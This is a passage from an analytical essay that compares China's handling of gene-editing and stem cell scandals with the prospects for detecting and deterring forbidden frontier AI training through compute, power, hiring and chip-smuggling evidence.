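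Shanghai punished a wider range of people than the authorities did in He Jiankui's case, where only the three defendants are known to have been penalized. This time, people who were supposed to supervise the research lost posts and rank, but the penalties were lighter towards the top. Xu, who chaired the committee that approved the trial, got a warning, and the list of those punished includes no leader of the medical school that had rejected the parents' complaint.

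The officials relied partly on the Party's disciplinary code and on rules for staff of public institutions. These work well on a professor at a state university but would work less directly on an engineer at a private AI company, whom the government can't simply dismiss.

Publicity is the best explanation for the change between September 2025 and July 2026. The university had the family's complaint for months and did nothing, then opened an inquiry within three days of the story. The state also had a commercial reason to act visibly. Foreign drug companies had been licensing Chinese therapies based on data from investigator-initiated trials, and in August two US lawmakers cited the girl's death and two others when they urged the Food and Drug Administration to scrutinize Chinese data more closely (The Straits Times, *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial*, 2026).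 Publicity explains the severity of the punishments less fully, because the investigators were also punishing the gifts and the paper.

### Will anyone face criminal charges?

No criminal case over the girl's death has come to light. The November notice does not refer anyone to the police, whereas two months after the edited babies became public, Guangdong's investigators promised to refer anybody suspected of a crime. Users of DXY, a Chinese forum for doctors, complained that the punishments were too lenient and asked why nobody had faced charges, according to Știrile ProTV's *Doi cercetători chinezi, concediați după moartea unei fetițe de șase ani*, which draws on the South China Morning Post. Caixin (财新网) called the notice the case's final act in its headline, *女童基因编辑死亡事件终局* (2026).

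A prosecution could still follow. He Jiankui was sentenced 13 months after his exposure, and the Shanghai investigators finished in under four months. But he was convicted of practising medicine without a qualification, a charge that would be hard to apply to a clinical trial led by a hospital doctor in a recognised hospital with an ethics committee's approval. The offence China created in 2021 covers implanting edited embryos, so it wouldn't apply to somatic editing. The 900,000 yuan that Yang received seems most likely to interest a prosecutor, but the city has so far treated it as a disciplinary matter.

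### The two cases side by side

| | He Jiankui | Qiu Zilong and Xinhua Hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status of the researcher | Associate professor at a new university, entrepreneur, member of a state talent programme | Deputy director of an institute at a leading medical school |
| Approval | Forged | Genuine, but without safety evidence the committee had requested |
| Who exposed it | MIT Technology Review, from a public registry entry | Science and Retraction Watch, from the parents' account and official documents |
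| What officials knew before exposure | Apparently nothing | Enough for a district to fine the hospital ten months earlier |
| Time from act to exposure | Between seven and eight months from the start of the twins' pregnancy; under two months from their birth | 16 months from the injection |
| Time from exposure to sanction | Four days to a suspension; eight weeks to dismissal; 13 months to a prison sentence | 16 weeks to dismissal |
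| Heaviest penalty | Three years in prison, a fine of 3 million yuan and lifetime bans | Dismissal and a five-year ban |

Scientific ambition helped expose both men. He Jiankui wanted to publish in Nature, which required authors to register human trials in a public repository, and MIT Technology Review found the entry he posted to comply. Qiu published in Nature, and his paper prompted the parents to complain. Either man would have been safer if he had kept his results secret.

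Qiu was dismissed after his patient died, a lighter punishment than He Jiankui's prison sentence. The cases differ in too many ways to conclude that seniority protected Qiu. He Jiankui made heritable changes to healthy embryos, whereas Qiu was trying to treat a sick child whose parents had come to him, through a channel that the law allowed. He Jiankui was also an unlicensed biophysicist, while Qiu was running an approved trial, and that legal difference could explain most of the gap in punishment.

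The September 2025 fine is stronger evidence of special treatment. The difference between embryos and body cells doesn't explain why the hospital paid only $3,600 or why the public wasn't told. Officials may have deferred to a famous hospital, or a district office may have followed its usual routine of finding a registration fault, issuing a small fine and closing the file. The public record doesn't show which. Either way, an authority close to the offender had the information and didn't use it until outsiders forced it to.

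### Is this case worse than He Jiankui's?

Joy Zhang, a sociologist who directs the Centre for Global Science and Epistemic Justice at the University of Kent, told CNN that the Shanghai case was "much more worrying". She said it involved established scientists at one of China's most prestigious universities, while He Jiankui had been a little-known entrepreneur at a recently founded institution. She added that the government's series of commitments to stronger ethics oversight since 2018 had evidently not worked.

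She slightly understates He Jiankui's standing, since state television had celebrated him, but her main point holds. Xinhua had a functioning committee that asked the right question and still approved the trial without an answer. That undermines the view, plausible after 2018, that the trouble came from the margins of Chinese science and that the big institutions would police themselves.

Calvin Ho, an associate professor at Monash Law School in Australia, was more forgiving in comments to CNN. He said the trial took place before there were clear governance arrangements, and that new national rules on such research came into force only in May 2026. The rules bring investigator-initiated trials under a national framework and require researchers to report adverse reactions. Ho said it would be speculation to claim that the rules would have changed the outcome, though he hoped the hospital would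 have taken more care.

He is right that no national authority had to review the trial before the injection, and the new rules might well have helped there. They do less to address what happened next, because the district already had rules it could enforce in September 2025 and chose a small fine. No official is known to have reopened the case in the 12 weeks between the new rules taking effect and the Science story appearing, but this is only mild evidence against the rules, since authorities seldom apply new rules to old conduct.

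Yanzhong Huang of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thought the number of mistakes made the Shanghai case very unusual, but he feared it was part of a much larger hidden problem. Within two weeks of the Science story, the death of a second child came to light.

### The HuidaGene trial

HuidaGene Therapeutics, a Shanghai company, confirmed on 5 August 2026 that a boy had died in a trial of its gene-editing treatment a year earlier. Bloomberg's *Child died in Chinese biotech firm’s gene editing trial* reports that the confirmation followed a months-long investigation by the American medical news site STAT. The boy had Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the muscle-wasting disease that He Jiankui now says he is studying. 聯合新聞網's *陸基因編輯試驗受試兒童死亡！2周內遭曝光第2起* reports that the trial ran at Shanghai Children's Medical Center, another hospital of the Jiao Tong medical school.

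The trial began in October 2024 and was meant to include about six boys aged four to eight, but enrolled only four, according to 虎嗅网's *又一例基因治疗患儿死亡背后* (2026). In May 2025 the company's chief executive at the time, Lu Yingming, told a conference that the first boy, on a low dose, had produced only traces of the protein he lacked. The company then raised the dose to about 100 trillion virus particles per kilogram of body weight. Researchers already knew that doses this high could cause severe reactions, as Lu later acknowledged. The fourth boy received the high dose in August 2025 and died of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure, after an extreme immune reaction.

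Lu left the company that year after failing to persuade it to disclose the full details, according to media reports summarised in *半月内两起儿童基因编辑试验死亡事件曝光，业内警示* (许, 2026). A trial registry marked the study as completed in February 2026. The record in SCGE's *Gene Therapy Trial Report*, a database of gene-editing trials, shows four participants and no posted results. It lists HuidaGene as the sponsor, although Chinese reports describe the study as investigator-initiated.

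HuidaGene said the hospital had reported the death through its ethics and oversight processes within the required time. If so, the case resembles the Xinhua case in one respect, which is that people inside the system knew and the public did not. There is no evidence that anyone withheld safety data from the ethics committee or took gifts.

Authorities have announced very little in response. HuidaGene told the press it had informed regulators and was working with them on follow-up, according to The Standard's *Second child dies in gene-editing trial in China within months*. No sanction against the company, the hospital or any doctor has come to light. The November notice on Qiu covers the same medical school but does not mention the boy. Shanghai's health commission has begun special inspections of clinical research on new biomedical technologies, which could in principle include the HuidaGene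 trial.

Cross (2026), in *Three deaths in China shake trust*, reported a third death in an investigator-initiated trial, of a therapy from RiboX Therapeutics. Xiao Xiao, co-founder of the gene-therapy company Belief BioMed, told 许 that similar trials approved by the national regulator had caused no deaths. He blamed the deaths on a rush to be first in the world. His company competes in this field, and a few deaths are little evidence for comparing the two systems, but his explanation fits the order of events in both children's trials.

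The HuidaGene case shows that foreign exposure doesn't guarantee punishment. Perhaps the trial broke no rule, since an ethics committee can approve a dangerous dose. Or perhaps a company's statement about a failed treatment caused less anger than parents describing payments, gifts and assurances of safety. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because HuidaGene said in August that it would share the full findings only when a journal published them.

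## What can a few exposed cases show about deterrence?

Nobody has publicly reported another gene-edited birth in China since the three children of He Jiankui's experiment. His prison sentence may explain part of that. But scientists may also have stayed away because they disapprove of the work and few parents want it, or somebody may have repeated it undetected. Only the first explanation would give Beijing a tool it could use on an AI developer.

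### Fear, disapproval and lack of demand

Hank Greely estimates that hundreds if not thousands of scientists could have repeated the experiment. They knew it had led to a prison sentence, and none has repeated it in eight years, which looks like deterrence.

But the rest of the world has the same record. McCarthy calls He Jiankui the "first and only known researcher" to engineer human embryos for implantation. A court in Shenzhen can do little to deter an embryologist in another country. Some other governments also treat the practice as a crime, so fear of punishment may matter abroad too, but when countries with very different courts all report no cases, something they share probably explains much of the result. The years before the scandal support the same conclusion. Chinese scientists first reported editing human embryos in 2015, using embryos that could not develop into babies. Over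 the next three years, with no prison sentence to deter anyone, only one team is known to have used edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

Scientists' disapproval is common across countries and was strong in China, but it was also narrow. Qubit's *Eltitkolták a kínai génszerkesztési kísérletet, amelybe belehalt egy hatéves kislány* (2026) reports that Qiu Zilong signed the 2018 open letter condemning He Jiankui. Six years later, his team's treatment killed a child. He was presumably sincere when he signed, but his objection to editing embryos did not make him cautious about editing a six-year-old's brain cells.

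Demand was weak as well. Fertility clinics can already wash the sperm of a father with HIV so that he doesn't pass on the virus, and they can screen embryos for many inherited diseases, so most couples would gain very little from editing. He Jiankui did find volunteers, but some may have joined mainly to get the IVF that Chinese rules denied them.

He Jiankui is a poor example of deterrence. BioEdge's *China's revised regulation on human genome editing* reported in 2023 that he was recruiting patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy for his new project, and he still hopes to modify embryos. The authorities' controls restrain only him, so it remains unclear whether his example deters others.

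### How much the silence proves

A gene-edited child looks like any other child, so a birth could stay secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each secret birth has a 30 per cent chance of becoming public, and that one exposure doesn't affect the next. The probability that three such births would all stay secret is 0.7^3, or about 34 per cent. If there had been no births, there would certainly be none to expose. The absence of public cases is therefore about 2.9 times as likely if there were no secret births as if there were three, which is evidence for none but not conclusive.

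The result depends heavily on the assumed chance of exposure:

| Chance that any one birth becomes public | One birth stays hidden | Three all stay hidden | Ten all stay hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 60% | 40% | 6% | under 0.1% |

Nobody knows which row is right. The silence is decent evidence against a thriving underground practice and weak evidence against one or two births.

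The upper rows seem more likely because none of the peers He Jiankui told went public, and an imitator would know to skip the registry entry that exposed him. Someone who watched his downfall may have learned not to edit embryos or may have learned not to tell anyone, and the public record would look the same either way.

Exposures also come in clusters. The deaths of the Shanghai girl and of the boy in the HuidaGene trial stayed out of the news for about a year or longer, then both became public within two weeks. A few days later, on 9 August 2026, RiboX reported the death of a patient with systemic sclerosis, an autoimmune disease (BioSpace, *Lawmakers urge FDA to enact new China policies after 3 gene therapy deaths*, 2026). These three disclosures in 18 days seem to have come from reporters asking questions and companies getting nervous. If hidden cases tend to surface together rather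 than independently, the chance that none surfaces is higher than the table gives.

### Who gets there first

Journalists exposed both He Jiankui and the Shanghai trial, which bears on whether the authorities usually find violations before outsiders do.

In another hypothetical example, a strong regulator finds half of all violations before any outsider does, so the chance that outsiders are first in both cases is 0.5^2, or 25 per cent. Under a weak regulator, outsiders are first 95 per cent of the time, so the chance is 0.95^2, or about 90 per cent. The two observed cases are therefore about 3.6 times as likely if the regulator is weak. A reader who thought the two kinds of regulator equally likely should now give the weak one a probability of about 78 per cent. A reader who started at 20 per cent should move to about 47 per cent.

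That is a modest update, and it depends on a debatable way of counting the cases. The Shanghai district had already fined Xinhua Hospital when the story appeared. If that counts as the regulator acting first, it was first in one of the two cases, and the evidence favours the view that the regulator is strong.

Public cases may also make a regulator look weaker than it is, if some penalties stay secret. The fine was secret until journalists reported it, and there may be others. Suppose the public hears about only a fifth of the violations that regulators find first, but all of those that outsiders find first. If a strong regulator finds 50 of 100 violations first, 10 of those become public, alongside the 50 found by outsiders. Outsiders then account for 50 of the 60 public cases, or 83 per cent. If a weak regulator finds only 5 first, outsiders account for 95 of the 96 public cases, or 99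 per cent.

| How to count | Chance with a strong regulator | Chance with a weak regulator | Evidence favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsiders came first in both cases | 25% | 90% | Weak, by 3.6 to 1 |
| Outsiders came first with He Jiankui, the district came first in Shanghai | 25% | 5% | Strong, by 5.3 to 1 |
| Outsiders came first in both, but the public hears of a fifth of regulators' finds | 69% | 98% | Weak, by 1.4 to 1 |

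The second row is a fair measure of whether any official will learn of a violation, and it is mildly encouraging. The first row is a better measure of whether officials will do anything serious before outsiders embarrass them, because the district's fine changed nothing. Halting dangerous AI work would require officials to act, so the more pessimistic first row is more relevant, though two cases are weak evidence either way.

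### A thousand trials and one punished team

Doctors in China have run many legal experiments of the kind that went wrong in Shanghai. The 2025 analysis that McCarthy cites, which covers 30,000 participants in more than a thousand investigator-initiated trials since 2015, is probably by Changping Laboratory, a research centre in Beijing. A press article carried by the data company Patsnap credits the laboratory with a similar count, and with finding that the number of these trials grew 11-fold between 2015 and early 2024. The article adds that China has no central database to monitor them, so the real total may be higher. *Gene and cell therapies in China* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2022) reports 953 trials begun by March 2021, but it includes trials under the national drug regulator, so the two totals can't be compared to measure growth.

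Most of these trials presumably broke no rule, but their total helps in estimating how often serious lapses are exposed. If 1 per cent of 1,000 trials had lapses as serious as Xinhua's, there would be ten such cases, and the authorities have publicly punished one. Either serious lapses are rarer than 1 per cent or most stay hidden.

Some testimony supports the second possibility. Several researchers told the science writer Jane Qiu that Chinese hospitals commonly fail to disclose adverse events (*What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry*, 2026). The founder of a rare-disease organisation told her, anonymously, of other trials for genetic disorders in which deaths had gone unreported. These accounts are second-hand and impossible to check, and failing to publish a death isn't always a violation, but they come from people in a position to know.

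Some deaths are also easier to overlook than others. In an earlier wave of Chinese trials, doctors gave cancer patients cells edited with CRISPR. BioSpace's *Are China’s CRISPR Clinical Trials Running off the Rails?* described one in which at least 19 of the 21 patients treated that year had died. A doctor at the hospital said that gene editing had caused none of the deaths, but gave no details. The science ministry had just asked for a report on another of the trials, its first request for information. The doctor may have been right, since the patients had cancer, but an outsider had no way to tell. The Shanghai girl's condition rarely kills, and her parents had kept recordings and complained. A harmful trial without those features would probably have stayed out of the newspapers.

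### The clinics that kept selling

Unproven stem cell treatments are a useful contrast because many people sell them, and selling them brings money but not scientific fame. Stem cells can develop into other kinds of cell, and clinics have offered injections of them for many different illnesses. China's health ministry began requiring its approval for clinical trials of cell therapies in 1993, according to *Development and regulation of stem cell‐based therapies in China*. Yet by 2006, Jane Qiu writes, patients were flocking to the country for unproven treatments.

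The state responded with a campaign that began in December 2011, when a notice told institutions to inspect and correct their own stem cell research and treatment, according to *Regenerative medicine in China*. In January 2012 the ministry ordered a halt to treatments it had not approved, and draft trial rules followed in 2013. *Clinical trial landscape analysis of stem cell therapy for autoimmune rheumatic diseases* describes the government's 2015 Administrative Measures on Stem Cell Clinical Research, under which the health and drug authorities supervise hospital studies. Self-inspection depends on offenders reporting themselves, and a business that the inspection would close has little reason to do so.

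Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old student with a rare cancer, died in April 2016 after paying for an unproven immunotherapy at a Beijing hospital he had found through Baidu, China's largest search engine. The treatment used immune cells rather than stem cells, but it was sold the same way. In the scandal that followed, the health ministry intervened, and the CAC, the internet regulator, helped to investigate Baidu.

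The best evidence of what happened next comes from *Stem cell 'therapy' advertisements in China*, which reports online searches from September 2020. At that point China had not authorised any stem cell product for sale, and advertising one was illegal. More than half of the results on the first ten pages of a Baidu search for "stem cell therapy" were advertising aimed at patients. A large Alibaba trading site had 2,596 online stores selling stem cell products directly to consumers. Some sellers relied on patients' testimonies, others on doctors' credentials, and others on what looked like educational material about the research.

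Eight years after the halt, and four years after Wei's death, sellers were advertising on the search engine at the centre of the scandal. The study counted stores and advertisements, not clinics treating patients, and some of the stores may have sold products not much more harmful than face cream. It also had no count from before 2012, so the campaigns may have substantially reduced the trade without ending it.

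The same failure has occurred outside China. The United States had at least 570 clinics selling stem cell treatments directly to patients by 2016, according to *The Stem Cell Hard Sell*. American regulators took legal action against one Florida clinic in 2019, two years after warning it. A 2025 review, *A narrative review on the therapeutic potential of stem cells*, puts the number of unregulated clinics worldwide at roughly 700 to 1,000 and names the United States, Mexico and Thailand as main locations. It doesn't name China, perhaps because the Chinese campaigns worked better than the advertisements suggest, or perhaps only because such counts miss clinics that advertise in Chinese.

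Sellers were easy to find because they have to reach customers, and officials could have run the same online search as the researchers. Sustaining enforcement was harder, because no single advertisement causes an outcry, closing one shop leaves thousands open, and campaigns eventually end.

Beijing changed its approach in 2026. The new rules ban hospitals from charging patients for clinical research and let qualified hospitals sell some cell therapies without registering them as drugs, The Straits Times reported. The trade press seemed optimistic, judging by the headline *China's new IIT rules expected to wipe out 'gray market'* (Sami, 2026; IIT stands for investigator-initiated trial). After 2012 and 2015, some scepticism is warranted, but a legal way to sell may draw away customers whom a ban never could. The legal route won't reach everyone. Leigh Turner, a professor at the University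 of California, Irvine, warned in BioEdge that commercial actors often exploit exceptions in research rules and test what they can get away with.

### Who is deterred, and who resembles them in AI

The record suggests that China deters people who need public credit better than people who sell without attracting national attention. A scientist who wants fame has to publish, which exposes him, whereas a stem cell seller needs only customers. The scientist also has a career that the state and his colleagues can take away. In November 2018, the credit still seemed within reach. Three people told MIT Technology Review that Nature at first thought He Jiankui's paper worth sending to reviewers. After the outcry, no ambitious scientist could expect a prize for repeating He's work.

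This is a moderately confident judgement at best, because disapproval and weak demand would also have kept scientists away from embryos. Qiu Zilong, who wanted credit as much as anyone, is an obvious exception. He avoided the act that would have disgraced him, but he took large risks in a field where success would have brought praise, and he left the dead patient out of his paper. Wanting credit can also lead researchers to disclose bad news, but slowly. HuidaGene submitted its analysis of the boy's death to a journal in January 2026, before the press exposed the death, and Jane Qiu notes that Cell published the findings, including the fatal case, on 26 October.

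Among AI developers, the credit-seekers are the university laboratories and start-ups that publish papers, release models for download and compete on public rankings to attract staff and investors. One that trained a forbidden model would probably either keep quiet and lose most of the benefit or announce it and get caught. The threat of punishment should deter such a developer, provided the ban is clear. If the threat fails, though, the announcement comes after training has finished, as He Jiankui's came after the births.

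In AI, the counterparts of the stem cell sellers are small businesses that run unregistered chatbots, strip the safeguards from models that others have released, or rent out computing power without asking what it is for. They are numerous and in demand, and a crackdown would probably reduce their number for a while. Few could afford to train a frontier model today, so for now they matter more for controlling misuse than for enforcing a ban on the largest training runs. That would change if the cost of training a model to a given capability kept falling.

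The biomedical record contains no good counterpart for a company that trains a forbidden model and uses it only internally, for instance to speed up its own research. The scientists needed journals and the clinics needed patients, so all of them had to deal with outsiders who could reveal what they were doing. A company using its own model would need neither readers nor customers, though it could still be exposed by its employees, its suppliers, or evidence of its chip and electricity use.

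## Is forbidden AI training easier to detect than a forbidden pregnancy?

Training a large model from scratch is much easier to detect than a gene-edited pregnancy because it takes so many chips and so much electricity. It is harder to recognise as forbidden, though, because a lawful run uses the same equipment in the same way. Developers can also improve a finished model with far less equipment, which outsiders may never notice.

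### What each one needs and leaves behind

Fertility clinics carry out nearly all the steps of He Jiankui's experiment for ordinary patients, and an edited child looks like any other. But sequencing the child's DNA would show whether someone had broken the law, which forbids implanting even one edited embryo.

| | Gene-edited pregnancy | Frontier training run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it needs | A couple, a fertility clinic, a few skilled people | Thousands of linked AI chips, a large power supply, a building, a team of engineers |
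| Who might notice | Clinic staff, colleagues, the parents | Chip sellers, the power company, local planners, data-centre staff, the engineers |
| What separates it from lawful work | Altered DNA, which a laboratory can test | The size and purpose of the run, which are in the company's own records |
| Time from start to result | About nine months | Roughly three months, often after a year or more of construction |
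| What remains | A living child | A file that anyone holding it can copy |

Officials can stop a forbidden training run more easily than a forbidden pregnancy. When Chinese officials learned of the second pregnancy from He Jiankui's experiment, they could offer the woman little beyond medical observation. Officials who found a forbidden training run halfway through could switch off the chips without harming anyone. After the run ends, AI becomes the harder case, because a company can copy the finished model to another country in hours.

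A training run also involves more people than a forbidden pregnancy. He Jiankui's manuscript had ten authors. As an illustration, if each insider independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the work, the chance of at least one report would be about 10 per cent with ten insiders and 87 per cent with 200. Real colleagues don't decide independently, though, and He Jiankui's peers kept quiet together. Engineers may also not know their run is forbidden. Even so, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblowers, interviews and spies among the most feasible ways to find secret AI projects.

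Companies also have to hire those people, whereas He Jiankui never had to advertise for an embryologist. *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, by the American research institute Epoch AI, describes an advert showing that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was looking into chips other than its usual ones.

### Why governments might control computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for policing AI through its hardware. It argues that computing power, or "compute", has four properties that make it a good point of control.

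Computing power is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large building with heavy cooling and power equipment. It is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one calculates. Its supply is concentrated in a few companies, chiefly the chip designer Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, which makes TSMC's most advanced machines.

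Sastry and colleagues rated compute "high" on all four criteria. On detectability, they rated engineers medium and data, algorithms and the finished model low. They want governments to look at development as well as use, because a copy of a model runs on relatively little hardware and officials would struggle to find every copy.

Embryo editing scores badly on the same test. The editing materials are cheap, many laboratories can make or buy them, and editing a single embryo is enough to break the law, so counting inputs is little help. The state can withhold only one input, access to a fertility clinic, because it licenses clinics and doctors. He Jiankui had to use fraud to get around that control.

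The fourth property helps Beijing less than it helps Washington, because Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are all outside the Chinese government's reach. Beijing can instead use the power grid, building permits, customs and Huawei, which makes the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's chips. These are probably enough to find a large site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests checking power grids for unexplained demand, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds inspections, infrared satellite images and the records of companies that supply data-centre parts. A government can do most of this more easily at home than foreign inspectors could.

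Sastry and colleagues concede that locating a data centre doesn't reveal which models its owner trains there. Finding that out would require the owner to monitor the machines and report on them, which raises privacy problems.

### How large is the run that inspectors would look for?

A training run of 10^26 FLOP is the level at which California's AI safety law applies to developers. To finish a run of that size in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a company would need to do about 1.16 × 10^19 calculations a second.

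An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision typical of training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 35 per cent of that rate, or 3.5 × 10^14 operations a second, the training run would need about 33,000 chips. At 50 per cent, it would need about 23,000.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power needed for 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts each. The 33,000 chips would therefore draw about 43 MW, or about 47 MW if cooling and other losses add a tenth. The paper cites a 2023 estimate that only about 500 data centres in the world had a capacity above 10 MW. There are more now, but Chinese officials could still list every site of this size.

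Smaller runs are much less conspicuous. Every row uses the same assumptions. The totals for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 come from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). DeepSeek published its own figure, while GPT-4's is an outside estimate.

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Power, before cooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The limit in MIRI's draft agreement | 10^24 | 330 | 0.4 MW |
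| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 1.4 MW |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6,900 | 9 MW |
| California's threshold | 10^26 | 33,000 | 43 MW |

DeepSeek-V3 was one of the strongest Chinese models of its day, and a cluster able to train it would fit inside an ordinary commercial building. MIRI's limit is lower still, so enforcing it means finding clusters of a few hundred chips. The 10^26 run is easy to spot, but a ban that starts at that size would miss most Chinese models with published compute figures.

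Newer Chinese training runs are bigger. A research group called UnemploymentLabs estimated that Kimi K3, by the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, was trained on 4,500 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 3,000, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). The group thought each run lasted two to three months. If a Blackwell chip does the work of about 2.5 H100s, Kimi K3 took around 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the California threshold. At roughly 2 kilowatts a chip, its cluster would draw about 9 MW. The group is not confident in its chip counts, so these estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

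Using Huawei's chips would take more chips and more power. If each did 60 per cent of the useful work of an H100 in training and drew the same power, the 10^26 run would need 55,000 chips and 72 MW. At 40 per cent, it would need 83,000 chips and about 107 MW. Those percentages are assumptions, but the increase isn't in doubt. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*, said Chinese companies make up for weaker chips by using more of them, and can afford to because electricity is cheap and the state subsidises the chips.

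A forbidden run on Huawei hardware would thus be easier to find, and Huawei would know who had bought the chips. But Epoch AI guesses that Chinese labs often use domestic chips to run models and seldom to train large ones from scratch. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output of AI computing power at under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Training on domestic chips may soon become more common, as The Standard reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next major model on Huawei chips.

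### Getting the same capability with less computing

Counting chips helps detect forbidden training only while a model's capability depends on chips. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the emerging view among researchers that training-compute thresholds are useful as a first screen but inadequate alone. There are three main reasons.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, used about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute, and was by most measures at least as capable. That is a little under a threefold reduction each year. If that pace held for four years, the 33,000-chip run would need only about 500 chips. One pair of models is weak evidence for a trend. Even if the trend held, the smaller run would only reproduce what was by then an old capability, but a government that had banned that capability would still have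 to find those 500 chips.

Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the ways to reach comparable capability while staying under a threshold. According to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*, all three companies have complained that Chinese start-ups distill their models. The three have an interest in complaining about competitors, and copying can explain only part of the Chinese labs' success. But if the complaints are accurate, the best evidence of distillation is in the American companies' customer logs, which Chinese inspectors can't read.

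The last reason is probably the most serious. After the main training run, developers often apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that this extra training can improve performance a lot with very little compute. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. One per cent of DeepSeek-V3's total is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which 11 H100s could do in 100 days while using too little electricity for a power company to notice.

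A developer who wanted to do something forbidden could start from one of the models that DeepSeek and its rivals publish for download. He Jiankui similarly added one illegal step to a procedure that clinics perform legally every day. The leading companies may spend far more than 1 per cent on reinforcement learning, in which case this stage would need a large cluster and become visible again.

A model can also perform better if it gets more computing time for each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could let a model trained below a threshold match one trained above it, though many of the techniques stop helping after a point. It suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models that have had the extra training needed to benefit. Inspectors would then need to know how a company trained its model as well as how much compute the training used.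 *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues more generally that wider compute rules are more intrusive, because regulators must learn what customers use the chips for.

Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, argues that developers could spread a large training run over many small sites instead of using one large building, and recommends whistleblower programmes, chip tracking and forensic accounting in response.

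### Chips in other countries

A couple who can't get a procedure in China can fly to a clinic abroad, and Chinese AI companies similarly use large amounts of computing power abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly by remotely using Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

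One such cluster could be big enough for the run worked out above. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* mentions a Wall Street Journal report of 36,000 Blackwell chips installed in Malaysia for ByteDance. At 2.5 H100s each, those chips equal 90,000 H100s, which could finish a 10^26 run in about 37 days.

These arrangements were mostly legal, because American export controls restricted where chips were shipped, not who used them remotely. But Chinese officials can't read a Malaysian electricity meter or walk into the building, so they would have to work from the company's payments, staff and network traffic in China. They could do that if they already suspected something.

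Washington began closing this gap in November 2026. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop* describes a new rule that requires licences for chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and restricts sales to foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing to Chinese firms. The Korea Times adds that data centres serving certain countries must now identify their end users. American officials may therefore soon know who is behind a training run in Johor before Chinese officials do. If the rule works well, it will also push Chinese training back into China, where Beijing can inspect it, though Washington presumably didn't intend to strengthen Chinese oversight.

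### Chips that officially never arrived

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought restricted chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, discounted the total for false or failed cases, and scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, which gave roughly 530,000. Separately, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gave roughly 700,000. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, which Epoch AI based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

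Other evidence supports a large total. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of equipment. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, they allegedly used a hair dryer to peel labels off real Nvidia servers and stuck them on dummies for inspectors to find. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said there was no evidence of smuggling, but in December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed it was happening.

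Even if Washington can't find these chips, Beijing might be able to, because the smugglers are hiding from American officials and have little to hide from Chinese ones. Selling restricted chips is not an offence in China. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for them in a partial search of three Chinese online marketplaces, and GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that Chinese universities and research institutes have bought them, according to public purchase records.

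Chinese customs officers also apparently logged servers that Malaysian officers did not. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI. The difference is consistent with smuggling.

Smuggling does weaken one proposed tool, an international register of chips, because smuggled chips would be missing from it or listed in the wrong country. Beijing would have to build its own inventory from customs data, sales records and site visits. It could probably do that for clusters of tens of thousands of chips, but it would have more trouble accounting for small clusters, because dealers handle a few hundred chips at a time.

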